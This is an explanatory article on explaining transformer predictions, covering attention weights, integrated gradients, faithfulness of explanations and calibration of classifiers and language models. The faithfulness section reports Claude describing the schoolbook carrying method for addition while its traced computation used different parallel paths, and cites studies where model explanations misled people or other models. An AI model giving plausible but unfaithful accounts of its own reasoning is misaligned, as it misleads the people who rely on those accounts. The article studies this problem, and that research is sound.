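# Softmax probabilities, attention patterns and integrated gradients as explanations of transformer predictions

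## How a transformer makes a prediction and what would explain it

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for each possible output. In a language model, the possible outputs are all the tokens that could come next. In a classifier, they are labels, such as "positive" and "negative" for a film review. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and most of today's large language models use it or a close variant.

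People who want to know why a transformer gave a particular answer often look at two sets of numbers that the network already computes. The output probabilities seem to measure the model's confidence. The attention weights, which govern how information moves between positions in the text, seem to show which words the model used. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer, suggested that self-attention "could yield more interpretable models" and included some attention patterns in an appendix. Integrated gradients is an alternative to attention weights that researchers apply to a trained model to divide a change in its output among the input words.

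How much each of these numbers explains depends on where in the computation it comes from, so it helps to follow one prediction from start to finish.

### From words to scores

If each word is a single token, a transformer given "The cat licked the plate until it was" has to predict the ninth token.

The model first looks up a learned vector, called an embedding, for each token. In the original transformer, this was a list of 512 numbers, and the model added a second vector encoding the token's position so that word order could affect the output. At this stage, the vector for "it" contains no information about cats or plates.

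The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 96 in the language model GPT-3. Each layer has attention heads, which move information between positions, and a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. Both add their output to the vector already at each position instead of overwriting it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream.

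An attention head multiplies each incoming vector by three learned matrices and so obtains a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value vector $v$ for every position. To update position $i$, it takes the dot product of the query at $i$ with the key at each position $j$, and a softmax turns the resulting scores into attention weights:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

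The head then adds up the value vectors in those proportions:

$$\text{output}_i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j\Big) W_O$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and $W_O$ is a fourth learned matrix that maps the result back into the residual stream. The sums run only over positions up to $i$, so that a language model cannot use later tokens. Vaswani and colleagues divided by $\sqrt{d}$ because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, which can push the softmax into a region where its gradients are too small for training.

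In the example, the query of a head at "it" might match the key at "plate", and the head would then bring over the value vector from "plate". The vector at "it" now carries information about a plate. In a later layer, a head at "was" can get that information from "it" without attending to "plate".

In these two equations, the queries and keys determine where a head takes information from, while the value vectors and $W_O$ determine what it takes and how it writes the result. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two functions are completely separable. An attention weight describes only where the information comes from. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* that a large weight on a very short vector adds almost nothing to the head's output.

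The feed-forward network comes after the attention heads. In the original design, it expands each 512-number vector to 2,048 numbers, sets the negative ones to zero and compresses the result back to 512. It works on each position separately and can change what the vector there represents, but attention weights don't record this change.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector at "was" by one more matrix to get a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) shows that, because each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, the logits are a sum, leaving aside some rescaling. The sum has one term for every attention head in every layer, one for every feed-forward network and one for the original embedding. Each attention pattern belongs to only one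 of these terms, and that term also depends on what earlier layers added to the vectors.

Some newer language models have even fewer softmax attention patterns to inspect. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) studies hybrid models, which use softmax attention in a few layers and linear attention, which has no softmax pattern, in the rest. It finds that the linear layers build the query that the softmax layers use for retrieval. The softmax pattern in such a model therefore shows where the information came from, but the layers that computed which place to retrieve from have no pattern to inspect.

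### One function in two places

The logits still need to become probabilities, and for this the model uses softmax a second time. If $z_t$ is the logit of token $t$, then

$$p_t = \frac{\exp(z_t)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u)}$$

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. Suppose that only three continuations are possible, and that "clean" has a logit of 2, "empty" 1 and "dry" 0. The exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model's confidence, the probability of its top choice, is 0.67.

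Adding 10 to every logit leaves the probabilities at 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, because each exponential and their total grow by the same factor, about 22,000, which cancels. The probabilities therefore depend only on the differences between logits. A token whose logit is one point higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable, whether the logits are 2 and 1 or −98 and −99.

Softmax discards the overall level of the scores, and its probabilities always add up to one, whatever the input. A film-review classifier that receives a soup recipe will still divide its probability between "positive" and "negative", because those are its only labels.

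The same arithmetic applies inside an attention head. Suppose that a head working at "it" computes scores of 2 for "plate", 1 for "cat" and 0 for "licked", with every other position far below. The attention weights are then 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the same numbers as before. Both sets of numbers look like percentages because softmax produced them, but they mean different things. An output probability is a forecast of the next token, and training raises the probability of whichever token came next in the text, so the forecast can be compared with the actual token. An attention weight is a mixing proportion inside one head of one layer. Ordinary training sets no target for it, and a weight of 0.67 doesn't correspond to any event that should happen 67% of the time.

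The output probabilities also depend on how developers trained the model. A base model has learned only to predict the next token. Developers can train it further to follow instructions, please raters or earn rewards, and the result is called a post-trained model. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the further stages for the open model OLMo 2 7B as supervised fine-tuning on example answers, direct preference optimization and reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify.

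### Three questions about one answer

Suppose the model writes "clean", and someone wants an explanation. They may be after any of three things.

They may want to know how likely the answer is to be right. The output probability measures this only if the model is calibrated, which means that answers given a probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time. Even with perfect calibration, a probability of 0.67 doesn't explain why the model gave that answer. A model that used the plate could give the same probability as one that ignored it and relied on how often "clean" follows "until it was".

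Someone may instead want to know where information moved. Attention weights are the natural measure because they control this movement, though every head in every layer has its own set.

Another question may be which inputs affected the model's output. If the text had said "ice" instead of "plate", the likely continuation would be "gone" instead of "clean", so "plate" made a difference. Integrated gradients is one way to measure this. It compares the actual input with a neutral reference input and credits each token with part of the difference in output. A cruder method is to delete or replace a word and run the model again.

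Most of the confusion comes from treating attention weights, which show how information moves between positions within a layer, as a measure of how much each input word influenced the prediction. Suppose the last-layer heads at "was" place nearly all their weight on "it", and the vector at "it" already contains information that an earlier head moved there from "plate". The weights correctly show the movement in the last layer, but someone who reads them as a ranking of important words will wrongly conclude that "it" determined the prediction and "plate" hardly mattered.

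In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) argue against using attention to explain predictions. They say researchers who do this usually want to find the input tokens most relevant to a prediction. Methods such as integrated gradients address that goal directly and typically take account of the whole path from the input embeddings to the output. An attention weight reflects only one point on that path, where the vectors may already mix several words. Bastings and Filippova also reject ease of use as a reason to choose attention, because a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass. They do not object to studying attention to learn what the heads do.

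Bastings and Filippova's position paper argues that attribution methods are designed to measure the right thing, but it doesn't show that they measure it accurately. They also concede that a set of scores per token is an explanation "only in a very narrow sense". One score per word is a poor fit when a prediction depends on a combination of words. In the example, neither "licked" nor "plate" leads to "clean" by itself, and it is not obvious how to split the credit between them.

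### Plausibility and faithfulness

An output probability can be judged against the observed rate of correct answers, but attention weights and attributions need a different standard. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two standards that researchers had often confused. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process.

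Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example of a plausible explanation that does not match the computation researchers found. They traced how the language model Claude adds 36 and 59, and found two paths working in parallel. One computes the rough size of the sum, the other determines the last digit precisely, and they combine to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the method taught in schools, adding the units and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people wrote, but had to find its own way of doing the sums. The tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation, so the researchers could have missed some carrying.

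The gap matters most when someone acts on the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but false, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people which explanations are good would not catch such cases, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need one. They also argue that an explanation can help people make better decisions without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words, and their decisions would improve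 even though every highlight was random.

Recent work on language models' explanations of their own answers partly supports this worry. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites studies in which people often found these explanations persuasive even when the prediction was incorrect. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) is more encouraging. It tested whether a model's explanation helps other models predict what the first model will do, and found that on average it does. But about 7% of explanations from frontier models, and about 15% from two small open-weight models, misled all the predicting models.

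Prediction is a useful test, but it doesn't quite measure faithfulness as Jacovi and Goldberg define it. The story about carrying the 1 would probably pass, since anyone who follows it will predict 95. Other tests miss other problems. Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly and compare it with the explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on the subject, notes that researchers rely on proxies, which make different assumptions and can give different results across tasks and models.

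Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that it is useful to judge explanations as simply faithful or unfaithful. An explanation approximates what the model did, so it leaves something out, and one can always find an input on which it is wrong. They propose measuring degrees of faithfulness instead. A method might be too unreliable for question answering but good enough for film reviews, or trustworthy only for some kinds of input. If they are right, a single counterexample shows little about attention weights or integrated gradients, and the useful experiments measure how often, and for which models and tasks, the scores match what the model used.

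## What an output probability says and how calibration is measured

Researchers can measure calibration on any set of questions with known answers by comparing how confident the model was with how often it was right.

### Defining calibration

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

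Here $\hat{Y}$ is the model's top choice, $Y$ is the correct answer and $\hat{P}$ is the model's confidence. The formula extends the earlier example of 80% to every level of confidence. Calibration is a property of a group of answers, because a single answer is either right or wrong. It also depends on where the inputs come from, so a classifier can be well calibrated on newspaper reviews but badly calibrated on tweets.

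This definition concerns only the top choice, but a stricter one covers every option. If a model gives "clean", "empty" and "dry" probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the stricter definition requires "empty" to be the next word for 24% of the inputs that get those three probabilities. Most studies use the weaker definition because it is more practical.

A reliability diagram is the usual way to picture calibration. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and plot each bin's accuracy against its confidence. A perfectly calibrated model gives a diagonal line, and points below the diagonal mean overconfidence. The diagram doesn't show how many answers each bin contains, so a point far from the diagonal may be based on only a few answers.

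Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It averages the gaps between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

where $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$ and $n$ is the total number of answers.

Suppose that a classifier labels 100 film reviews. It has a confidence of 0.9 on 60 of them and gets 45 right, which is an accuracy of 0.75 and a gap of 0.15. It has a confidence of 0.6 on the other 40 and gets 24 right, which is an accuracy of 0.6 and no gap. The ECE is

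$$0.6 \times 0.15 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.09$$

An ECE of 0.09 means that confidence and accuracy differ by nine percentage points on average, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. The gap can be larger in some bins, and someone who acts only on the classifier's most confident answers faces a gap of 15 points. ECE is also separate from the error rate, since 31 of the answers are wrong.

### What the bins hide

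The true calibration error is an average over all the inputs the model might receive. Nobody can compute it, because nobody knows the distribution of those inputs, as Atarashi, Oyama and colleagues explain in *Probability Bounding* (2026). Expected calibration error (ECE) estimates it from a finite test set, and the estimate depends on how the predictions are grouped into bins.

Wide bins can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a model gives 50 answers at a confidence of 0.82 and 50 at 0.98, and 45 are right in each group. With five equal bins, all 100 answers fall in the bin from 0.8 to 1. Their average confidence and accuracy are both 0.90, so the ECE is zero. With ten equal bins, the two groups fall in separate bins, each with a gap of 0.08 between confidence and accuracy, so the ECE is 0.08.

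Narrow bins have the opposite problem. If a bin contains one answer with a confidence of 0.7, its accuracy can only be 0 or 1, so the gap is at least 0.3 even if the model is perfectly calibrated. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) shows that this second bias is larger for less accurate models. In one family of image classifiers, the more accurate models appeared better or worse calibrated depending on the number of bins.

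ECE also depends on how the scores are spread across the bins. *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026) tested transformer classifiers that look for errors in medical reports. For all but one model, between 80% and 98% of the scores were in the two bins nearest 0 and 1. With scores this concentrated, ECE mostly measures whether near-certain scores are right and gives little information about a score of 0.6. One remedy is to choose the bin edges so that each bin holds about the same number of scores. *How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack* (2026) found that, in a task where each text can have several labels, such bins give more reliable estimates than bins of equal width.

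ECE also doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) compares three classifiers and finds that the best one by ECE is not the best by a signed version of ECE. In the signed version, however, overconfidence in one bin can cancel underconfidence in another.

Two classifiers can both have a perfect ECE of zero but differ in how useful their probabilities are. Suppose each is right on 80 of 100 reviews. The first always has a confidence of 0.8, so its confidence can't help anyone find the 20 mistakes. The second has a confidence of 0.98 on 50 reviews, where it gets 49 right, and 0.62 on the other 50, where it gets 31 right. Anyone who rechecks the 50 reviews with lower confidence will find 19 of its 20 mistakes.

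The Brier score distinguishes these two classifiers. In its simplest form, it is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and the first classifier scores 0.16 while the second scores about 0.13. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) report the Brier score alongside ECE for this reason, together with the log loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer.

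### Overconfidence and temperature scaling

Much of the current interest in calibration goes back to Guo and colleagues. Research from 2005 had found that neural networks usually gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class tasks, but Guo and colleagues found that this was no longer true of the networks of 2017. They compared LeNet, a five-layer design from 1998, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The ResNet was more accurate, but its confidence was far higher than its accuracy, so its ECE was 16.53%, against 4.85% for LeNet.

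Their explanation starts from the log loss, which networks like these minimize in training. The loss on an example is about 0.105 if the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, and about 0.010 if it gives 0.99. A large network that classifies nearly all of its training examples correctly can therefore keep reducing the loss by becoming more confident. It still makes mistakes on new images, but now makes them with high confidence.

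The training curves fit this account. Late in the training of a 110-layer ResNet, the error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the log loss on them rose. Guo and colleagues also found that calibration worsened as they made networks deeper or wider or used less weight decay, a penalty on large weights, but they did not claim that these changes caused the miscalibration.

The remedy they recommend, temperature scaling, is very simple. It divides every logit by the same positive number $T$ before the softmax:

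$$p_t = \frac{\exp(z_t / T)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u / T)}$$

The earlier logits of 2 for "clean", 1 for "empty" and 0 for "dry" gave probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Dividing these logits by a temperature of 2 gives 1, 0.5 and 0. Their exponentials are about 2.72, 1.65 and 1, so the probabilities become about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, and a temperature below 1 raises it. The order of the options never changes, so the model gives the same answers with the same accuracy.

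Developers choose $T$ by minimizing the log loss on examples kept out of training. For the ResNet on CIFAR-100, this cut the ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%. A more flexible method, which fits a matrix instead of a single number, raised the ECE to 25.49% because it overfitted the small set of held-out examples.

Temperature scaling corrects confidence that is too high or too low overall, but it does little to help separate correct answers from incorrect ones. In a two-class model it doesn't help at all, because it leaves the answers in the same order of confidence.

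### Newer models and unfamiliar data

Guo and colleagues tested networks that were not transformers, and their results did not generalize to all large or accurate models. Minderer and colleagues measured the calibration of 180 image classifiers from 16 families. Vision transformers, which apply the transformer design to patches of an image, were among the most accurate and the best calibrated. Within most families, larger models were slightly worse calibrated but more accurate. Neither size nor the amount of training data fully explained the differences between families, and the researchers suspect that architecture plays a large part.

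They also tested the models on changed data, such as blurred or pixelated photographs. Calibration generally got worse as the damage increased, but more slowly for vision transformers and for larger models. This matters because someone who uses a classifier rarely controls the inputs it receives.

Four years later, however, Hekler and colleagues found that some newer image models were underconfident. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows ideas from transformers, had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, while an older vision transformer had 81.8% and 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced their ECEs to 0.016 and 0.021, respectively. The newer models made more mistakes on corrupted images, but their ECE went down because their accuracy fell towards their confidence. On those images, a temperature chosen on clean images could make calibration worse than no correction.

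For text, the most informative early test of calibration is *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, by Desai and Durrett (2020). They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on three tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, whether two questions mean the same thing, and which of four endings best continues a description. They tested each model on data similar to its training data and on a related but different dataset. They chose the temperature using only the data similar to the training data.

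| Task and test data | BERT: ECE before scaling | After scaling | RoBERTa: ECE before scaling | After scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, familiar | 2.54% | 1.14% | 1.93% | 0.84% |
| Inference, unfamiliar | 7.03% | 3.61% | 3.62% | 1.46% |
| Paraphrase, familiar | 2.71% | 0.97% | 2.33% | 0.88% |
| Paraphrase, unfamiliar | 8.51% | 7.15% | 9.55% | 7.86% |
| Endings, familiar | 2.49% | 0.85% | 1.76% | 0.76% |
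| Endings, unfamiliar | 12.62% | 12.83% | 11.93% | 11.22% |

Both models were well calibrated on familiar data even before scaling. Their calibration errors were about two to seven times as large on unfamiliar data, and scaling helped unevenly. It left the errors almost unchanged on the unfamiliar endings, which come from a dataset designed to be hard for models of this kind. BERT's accuracy was 34% on those endings, compared with 79% on the familiar ones.

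Desai and Durrett also tried label smoothing, which trains the model towards a probability of 0.9 for the correct option instead of 1. This lowered RoBERTa's ECE on the unfamiliar endings from 11.93% to 2.14%, but it made the model's probabilities too low on the familiar ones, where ECE rose from 1.76% to 8.81%.

Later results for text classifiers are mixed. On the medical reports, BERT models with six or more layers had an ECE of about 0.03, while a four-layer version had 0.165. But *Bag of Tricks for In-Distribution Calibration of Pretrained Transformers* (2023) cites earlier work in which smaller transformers gave more reliable predictions. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) again finds slightly higher errors on unfamiliar data, roughly 0.06 against 0.05 for its text encoders. Calibration is harder to measure for language models that write free text, because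 they can word the same answer in many ways.

Calibration therefore needs to be measured for each model and each kind of data. Accuracy also matters. Minderer and colleagues considered a system that can decline to answer when its confidence is low, as a medical system might. In the pairs of models they compared, the more accurate model usually had a lower total penalty than the better-calibrated one.

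### Whether confidence explains a prediction

Guo and colleagues write that calibrated confidence is important for interpretability because it helps users decide when to trust a network whose decisions are hard to interpret. Desai and Durrett make a similar case while accepting that the model's mechanism "may be uninterpretable". These are reasonable claims about when to trust a model's answer, not about how the model reached it.

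Calibration depends only on the confidence of each answer and whether it was right. Two classifiers with the same outputs on a test set therefore have the same ECE, whatever they compute internally. Suppose a website's film reviews carry source tags, and one tag appears on exactly the reviews containing the word "terrible". Nine in ten of these reviews are negative. One classifier uses the word and the other uses the tag, and both give these reviews a 0.9 probability of being negative. Both are calibrated on these reviews, and no statistic computed from their probabilities can distinguish them. If the website changes its tags, only the classifier that uses the tag will fail.

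*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (Kina and Petersen, 2026) studies a real case of this kind, using classifiers that detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so the drain often appears in the same images, and a classifier can learn to detect the drain. Kina and Petersen trained an image network on data in which 75% of the patients with a collapsed lung had a drain and 75% of the others had none.

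They then measured how often the network gave a patient with a collapsed lung a higher score than a patient without one. It did so 99.5% of the time when only the patient with the collapsed lung had a drain, but just 22.6% of the time when only the other patient had a drain, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

Kina and Petersen argue that ordinary training calibrates a classifier to the rate of disease in each group of patients, here those with and without chest drains. High scores for patients with drains are correct on average in data like the training data, so a classifier can be well calibrated on such data even if it relies on the drain. On a test set where half of the patients in each group had a collapsed lung, one of their classifiers was overconfident for patients with drains and underconfident for the rest.

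A calibration test can therefore reveal that a model relies on the wrong cue, but only if someone already suspects the cue and has data in which it doesn't match the label. *UNMASK* (2026) uses the same idea to screen text classifiers. It takes texts that contain a suspected cue but don't have the label it suggests, and checks whether the model still predicts that label unusually often. In the example, these texts would be positive reviews that carry the tag.

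Bihani and Rayz (2024), in *The Reliability Paradox*, make a stronger claim. They fine-tuned five transformers on eight text datasets and report that the better-calibrated models tended to rely more on shortcuts. The evidence for this trend is weak. They classify a prediction as a shortcut if its most important words are also strongly associated with the label, so relying on "awesome" to recognize a positive review counts as one. They find the important words with integrated gradients, whose accuracy is in question.

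Some of the reported calibration errors also look wrong. On one set of film reviews, the errors are about 0.45, although the models' scores on the task imply about 90% accuracy. A two-class model's confidence can't fall below 0.5, so an error that large would require almost every confidence to be close to 0.5.

In a more useful comparison, they found that the transformer DeBERTa had similar accuracy and a low ECE on two tasks, 0.03 for sorting questions by type and 0.01 for sorting news by topic. According to the attributions, it relied more on function words and punctuation for the questions and more on content words for the news. The similar calibration scores did not reflect this difference.

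Temperature scaling gives another reason not to read confidence as an explanation. At a temperature of 2, the model's confidence in "clean" falls from 0.67 to 0.51, but every step up to the logits stays the same, including how the model uses "plate" and "licked". If confidence explained the answer, 0.67 and 0.51 would be different explanations of the same computation.

A single probability may not identify the inputs that a model used, but changing an input and measuring how the probability changes can. Deleting "terrible" from a review while leaving the tag in place might lower the probability of "negative" from 0.9 to 0.5 in the first classifier but leave it at 0.9 in the second. Researchers test most explanations this way, by changing an input or an internal value and recording how much the output probability changes.

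The choice between measuring in probabilities and in logits still affects the result. Suppose that in a two-class model, deleting a word lowers the gap between the two logits by 2. If the gap was 4, the probability of the top class falls from 0.98 to 0.88, a drop of 10 points. If the gap was 1, it falls from 0.73 to 0.27, a drop of 46 points. At a temperature of 2, the drops become about 15 and 24 points, although the effect on the logits is the same. A word can therefore seem unimportant just because the model was already nearly certain, and comparisons between inputs can differ depending on which measure is used.

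## When language models' probabilities are calibrated

A classifier gives each label a single probability, but a language model can word the same answer in many ways and spreads its probability across those wordings. Researchers testing the model's calibration therefore first have to choose which probability to test.

### Tokens, strings and answers

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France and has only three possible responses: "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.3 and "Lyon" with probability 0.2. The most probable string has a probability of 0.5, but the answer Paris has a probability of 0.8 because two of the strings give that answer.

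The softmax at the end of the network gives probabilities for single tokens. The probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$p(z \mid x) = \prod_i p(z_i \mid x, z_1, \dots, z_{i-1})$$

Here $x$ is the question and $z_i$ is the $i$-th token of the response $z$. The probability of an answer $a$ is then a sum over every string that expresses it:

$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_{z \text{ expresses } a} p(z \mid x)$$

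Researchers sometimes average the token probabilities instead, and *BaseCal* (2026) includes this average among the confidence measures it compares. If "It's Paris" consists of three tokens with probabilities of 0.3, 1 and 1, the average is about 0.77, which differs from both the probability of the string (0.3) and the probability of the answer (0.8).

Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem because the whole answer is one letter. Researchers take the logits of A, B, C and D and apply a softmax to those four alone. Much of the early evidence on language models' calibration comes from tests like this, according to *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025). The paper cites OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) as evidence that base models' token probabilities are typically calibrated. It cites the same report and *Language Models (Mostly) Know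 What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) for the finding that reinforcement learning from human feedback often harms calibration on multiple-choice questions. These results left open whether models are also calibrated when they answer in their own words.

### Estimating the probability of an answer

Nobody can list every string that expresses an answer, so Nakkiran and colleagues estimated the sum of their probabilities by sampling. They put five example questions with answers in the prompt and drew 50 responses to each test question at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. They grouped the responses by meaning. For most of the mathematics questions, a program extracted the final answer. For trivia, another language model reduced each response to a short answer and judged whether two answers, such as "Seattle, WA" and "Seattle", meant the same.

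The model's confidence is the share of responses in the largest group, and the outcome is whether that group's answer is right. If 40 of the 50 responses give Paris as the answer, the confidence is 0.8. The estimate is rough for any one question, with a standard error of about 0.06 when the true probability is 0.8, but each test used up to 10,000 questions. The researchers measured calibration error with a smoothed version of expected calibration error (ECE) that behaves much like ECE with bins 0.05 wide.

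### Why next-token training could calibrate answers

Base models are trained to predict the next token, without an explicit target for the probability of an answer. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that calibration can still emerge, because training loss is easy to reduce when a model is miscalibrated.

A model might be right only 70% of the time when it gives its top answer a probability of 0.8. We can correct this by multiplying the probability of every string that expresses the top answer by about 0.58, then rescaling all the probabilities so that they add up to one. In the example, "Paris" falls from 0.5 to 0.44, "It's Paris" falls from 0.3 to 0.26, and "Lyon" rises from 0.2 to 0.30, so the answer Paris has a probability of 0.70. Making this change on every question with a confidence of 0.8 reduces the average log loss on those questions by about 0.028.

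Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model's top answers are perfectly calibrated if and only if no adjustment that depends only on the model's confidence can reduce its loss. The proof works for any way of grouping strings into answers.

The next step is an assumption: that training a base model leaves no improvement that would have been easy to learn. Earlier theoretical work supports this only in part. The researchers also need to show that the adjustment is easy to learn, which is not obvious, because a language model can change the probability of an answer only by changing the probabilities of individual tokens. They show that the new probability of the next token $z_i$ is proportional to

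$$p(z_i \mid x, z_1, \dots, z_{i-1}) \times \big(1 + (m - 1)\, g_i\big)$$

where $m$ is the multiplier, 0.58 in the example, and $g_i$ is the probability that the response will end up giving the top answer if $z_i$ comes next. For "Lyon", $g_i$ is 0 and the token's probability stays the same before rescaling. For "Paris", $g_i$ is 1 and the probability is multiplied by 0.58. A token like "The", which could lead to either answer, gets a multiplier in between. The adjustment is simple if the model can already compute $g_i$, and for the first token this means predicting its own answer before it has written anything.

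Nakkiran and colleagues tested this condition on five base models from the Qwen2.5 family, using GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. For each model, they trained a small set of extra weights to immediately give the answer the model would otherwise have reached, whether right or wrong. Calibration error was low in the settings where this was easy to learn. Fifteen settings on one dataset are modest evidence, but the test is useful because it can predict calibration without requiring the correct answers.

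This theory also suggests why image classifiers vary so much in calibration. Developers of language models usually stop training before the loss on held-out text starts to rise, but classifier developers often continue as long as the error rate falls. This happened with the ResNet that became more accurate while its log loss on test images rose.

The argument applies only to questions similar to the training data. For instance, Nakkiran and colleagues would expect models to be miscalibrated on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

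### What 650 evaluations found

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on open models with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. They used two datasets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2, and two of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, which was hard for earlier OpenAI models. The tested models answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, on the mathematics problems, after step-by-step reasoning.

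Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a phrase or in a sentence. This held even for models with a billion parameters or fewer, and a base model's accuracy did not correlate with its calibration error. A small model can get most questions wrong and still be calibrated if its answers vary enough from one response to the next.

Post-training and step-by-step reasoning often broke this calibration. The errors for three Qwen3 models on OpenMathInstruct-2 show how large the differences can be:

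| Model | Base: phrase | Base: sentence | Base: step by step | Post-trained: phrase | Post-trained: sentence | Post-trained: step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.230 | 0.941 | 0.490 | 0.099 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.203 | 0.947 | 0.507 | 0.126 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.030 | 0.024 | 0.202 | 0.951 | 0.504 | 0.154 |

An error of about 0.95 is possible only if a model is almost certain and almost always wrong. The test may partly explain these extreme figures, because some models, especially Qwen models, reasoned at length even when the prompt asked for a short answer, and the researchers discarded those responses. The errors for full sentences are still around 0.5, compared with 0.03 or less for the base models.

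Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B to see which stage of post-training worsens calibration: the base model, a version with supervised fine-tuning on example responses, and a version with both supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization, which makes preferred responses more probable relative to rejected ones. The version trained with direct preference optimization was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated.

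Theory predicts that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning favor calibrated probabilities, because both minimize log loss, which is lowest on average when the probabilities match the frequencies in the data. Preference training and reinforcement learning optimize different objectives. Suppose a model is rewarded for each correct answer, and its best guess on a certain kind of question is right 60% of the time. Always giving that guess maximizes the reward, but it raises the model's confidence to 100% while its accuracy stays at 60%.

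Step-by-step reasoning made base models underconfident on mathematics. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right, but often only a modest majority of the sampled solutions, or fewer, reached it. For example, if 30 of 50 solutions reach the correct answer and the other 20 make different mistakes, the confidence is only 0.6. The same models were calibrated on the same kind of problem when they had to answer immediately. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that a model cannot predict its final answer before working through the problem.

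The underconfidence depends on how they score the answers. They compare the share of the 50 responses in the largest group with the accuracy of that group's answer, which is in effect the accuracy of a vote. If the vote is always right, the largest group's share equals the accuracy of a single response. A confidence of 0.6 would then be too low for the vote but a good forecast for a single sampled solution.

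Post-trained models were also underconfident on GSM8K when they reasoned step by step, but overconfident on the harder OpenMathInstruct-2 problems. Post-training and written reasoning therefore don't shift confidence by a fixed amount that one correction could undo.

### How consistent the effect of post-training is

The November 2025 version of the paper attributes miscalibration specifically to reinforcement learning. In the abstract for the ICLR 2026 conference, Nakkiran and colleagues attribute it to instruction-tuning procedures in general, and there is evidence that supervised fine-tuning can also harm calibration. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, compared open models before and after instruction tuning on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. The tuned models were visibly overconfident, and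 supervised fine-tuning on a standard instruction dataset was enough to increase the calibration error.

This is consistent with the theory, which implies calibration only on data similar to the model's training data. Huang and colleagues treat exam questions as unfamiliar data for a model fine-tuned on instructions. They suggest that fine-tuning makes the model's internal features less diverse, which would worsen calibration on such data.

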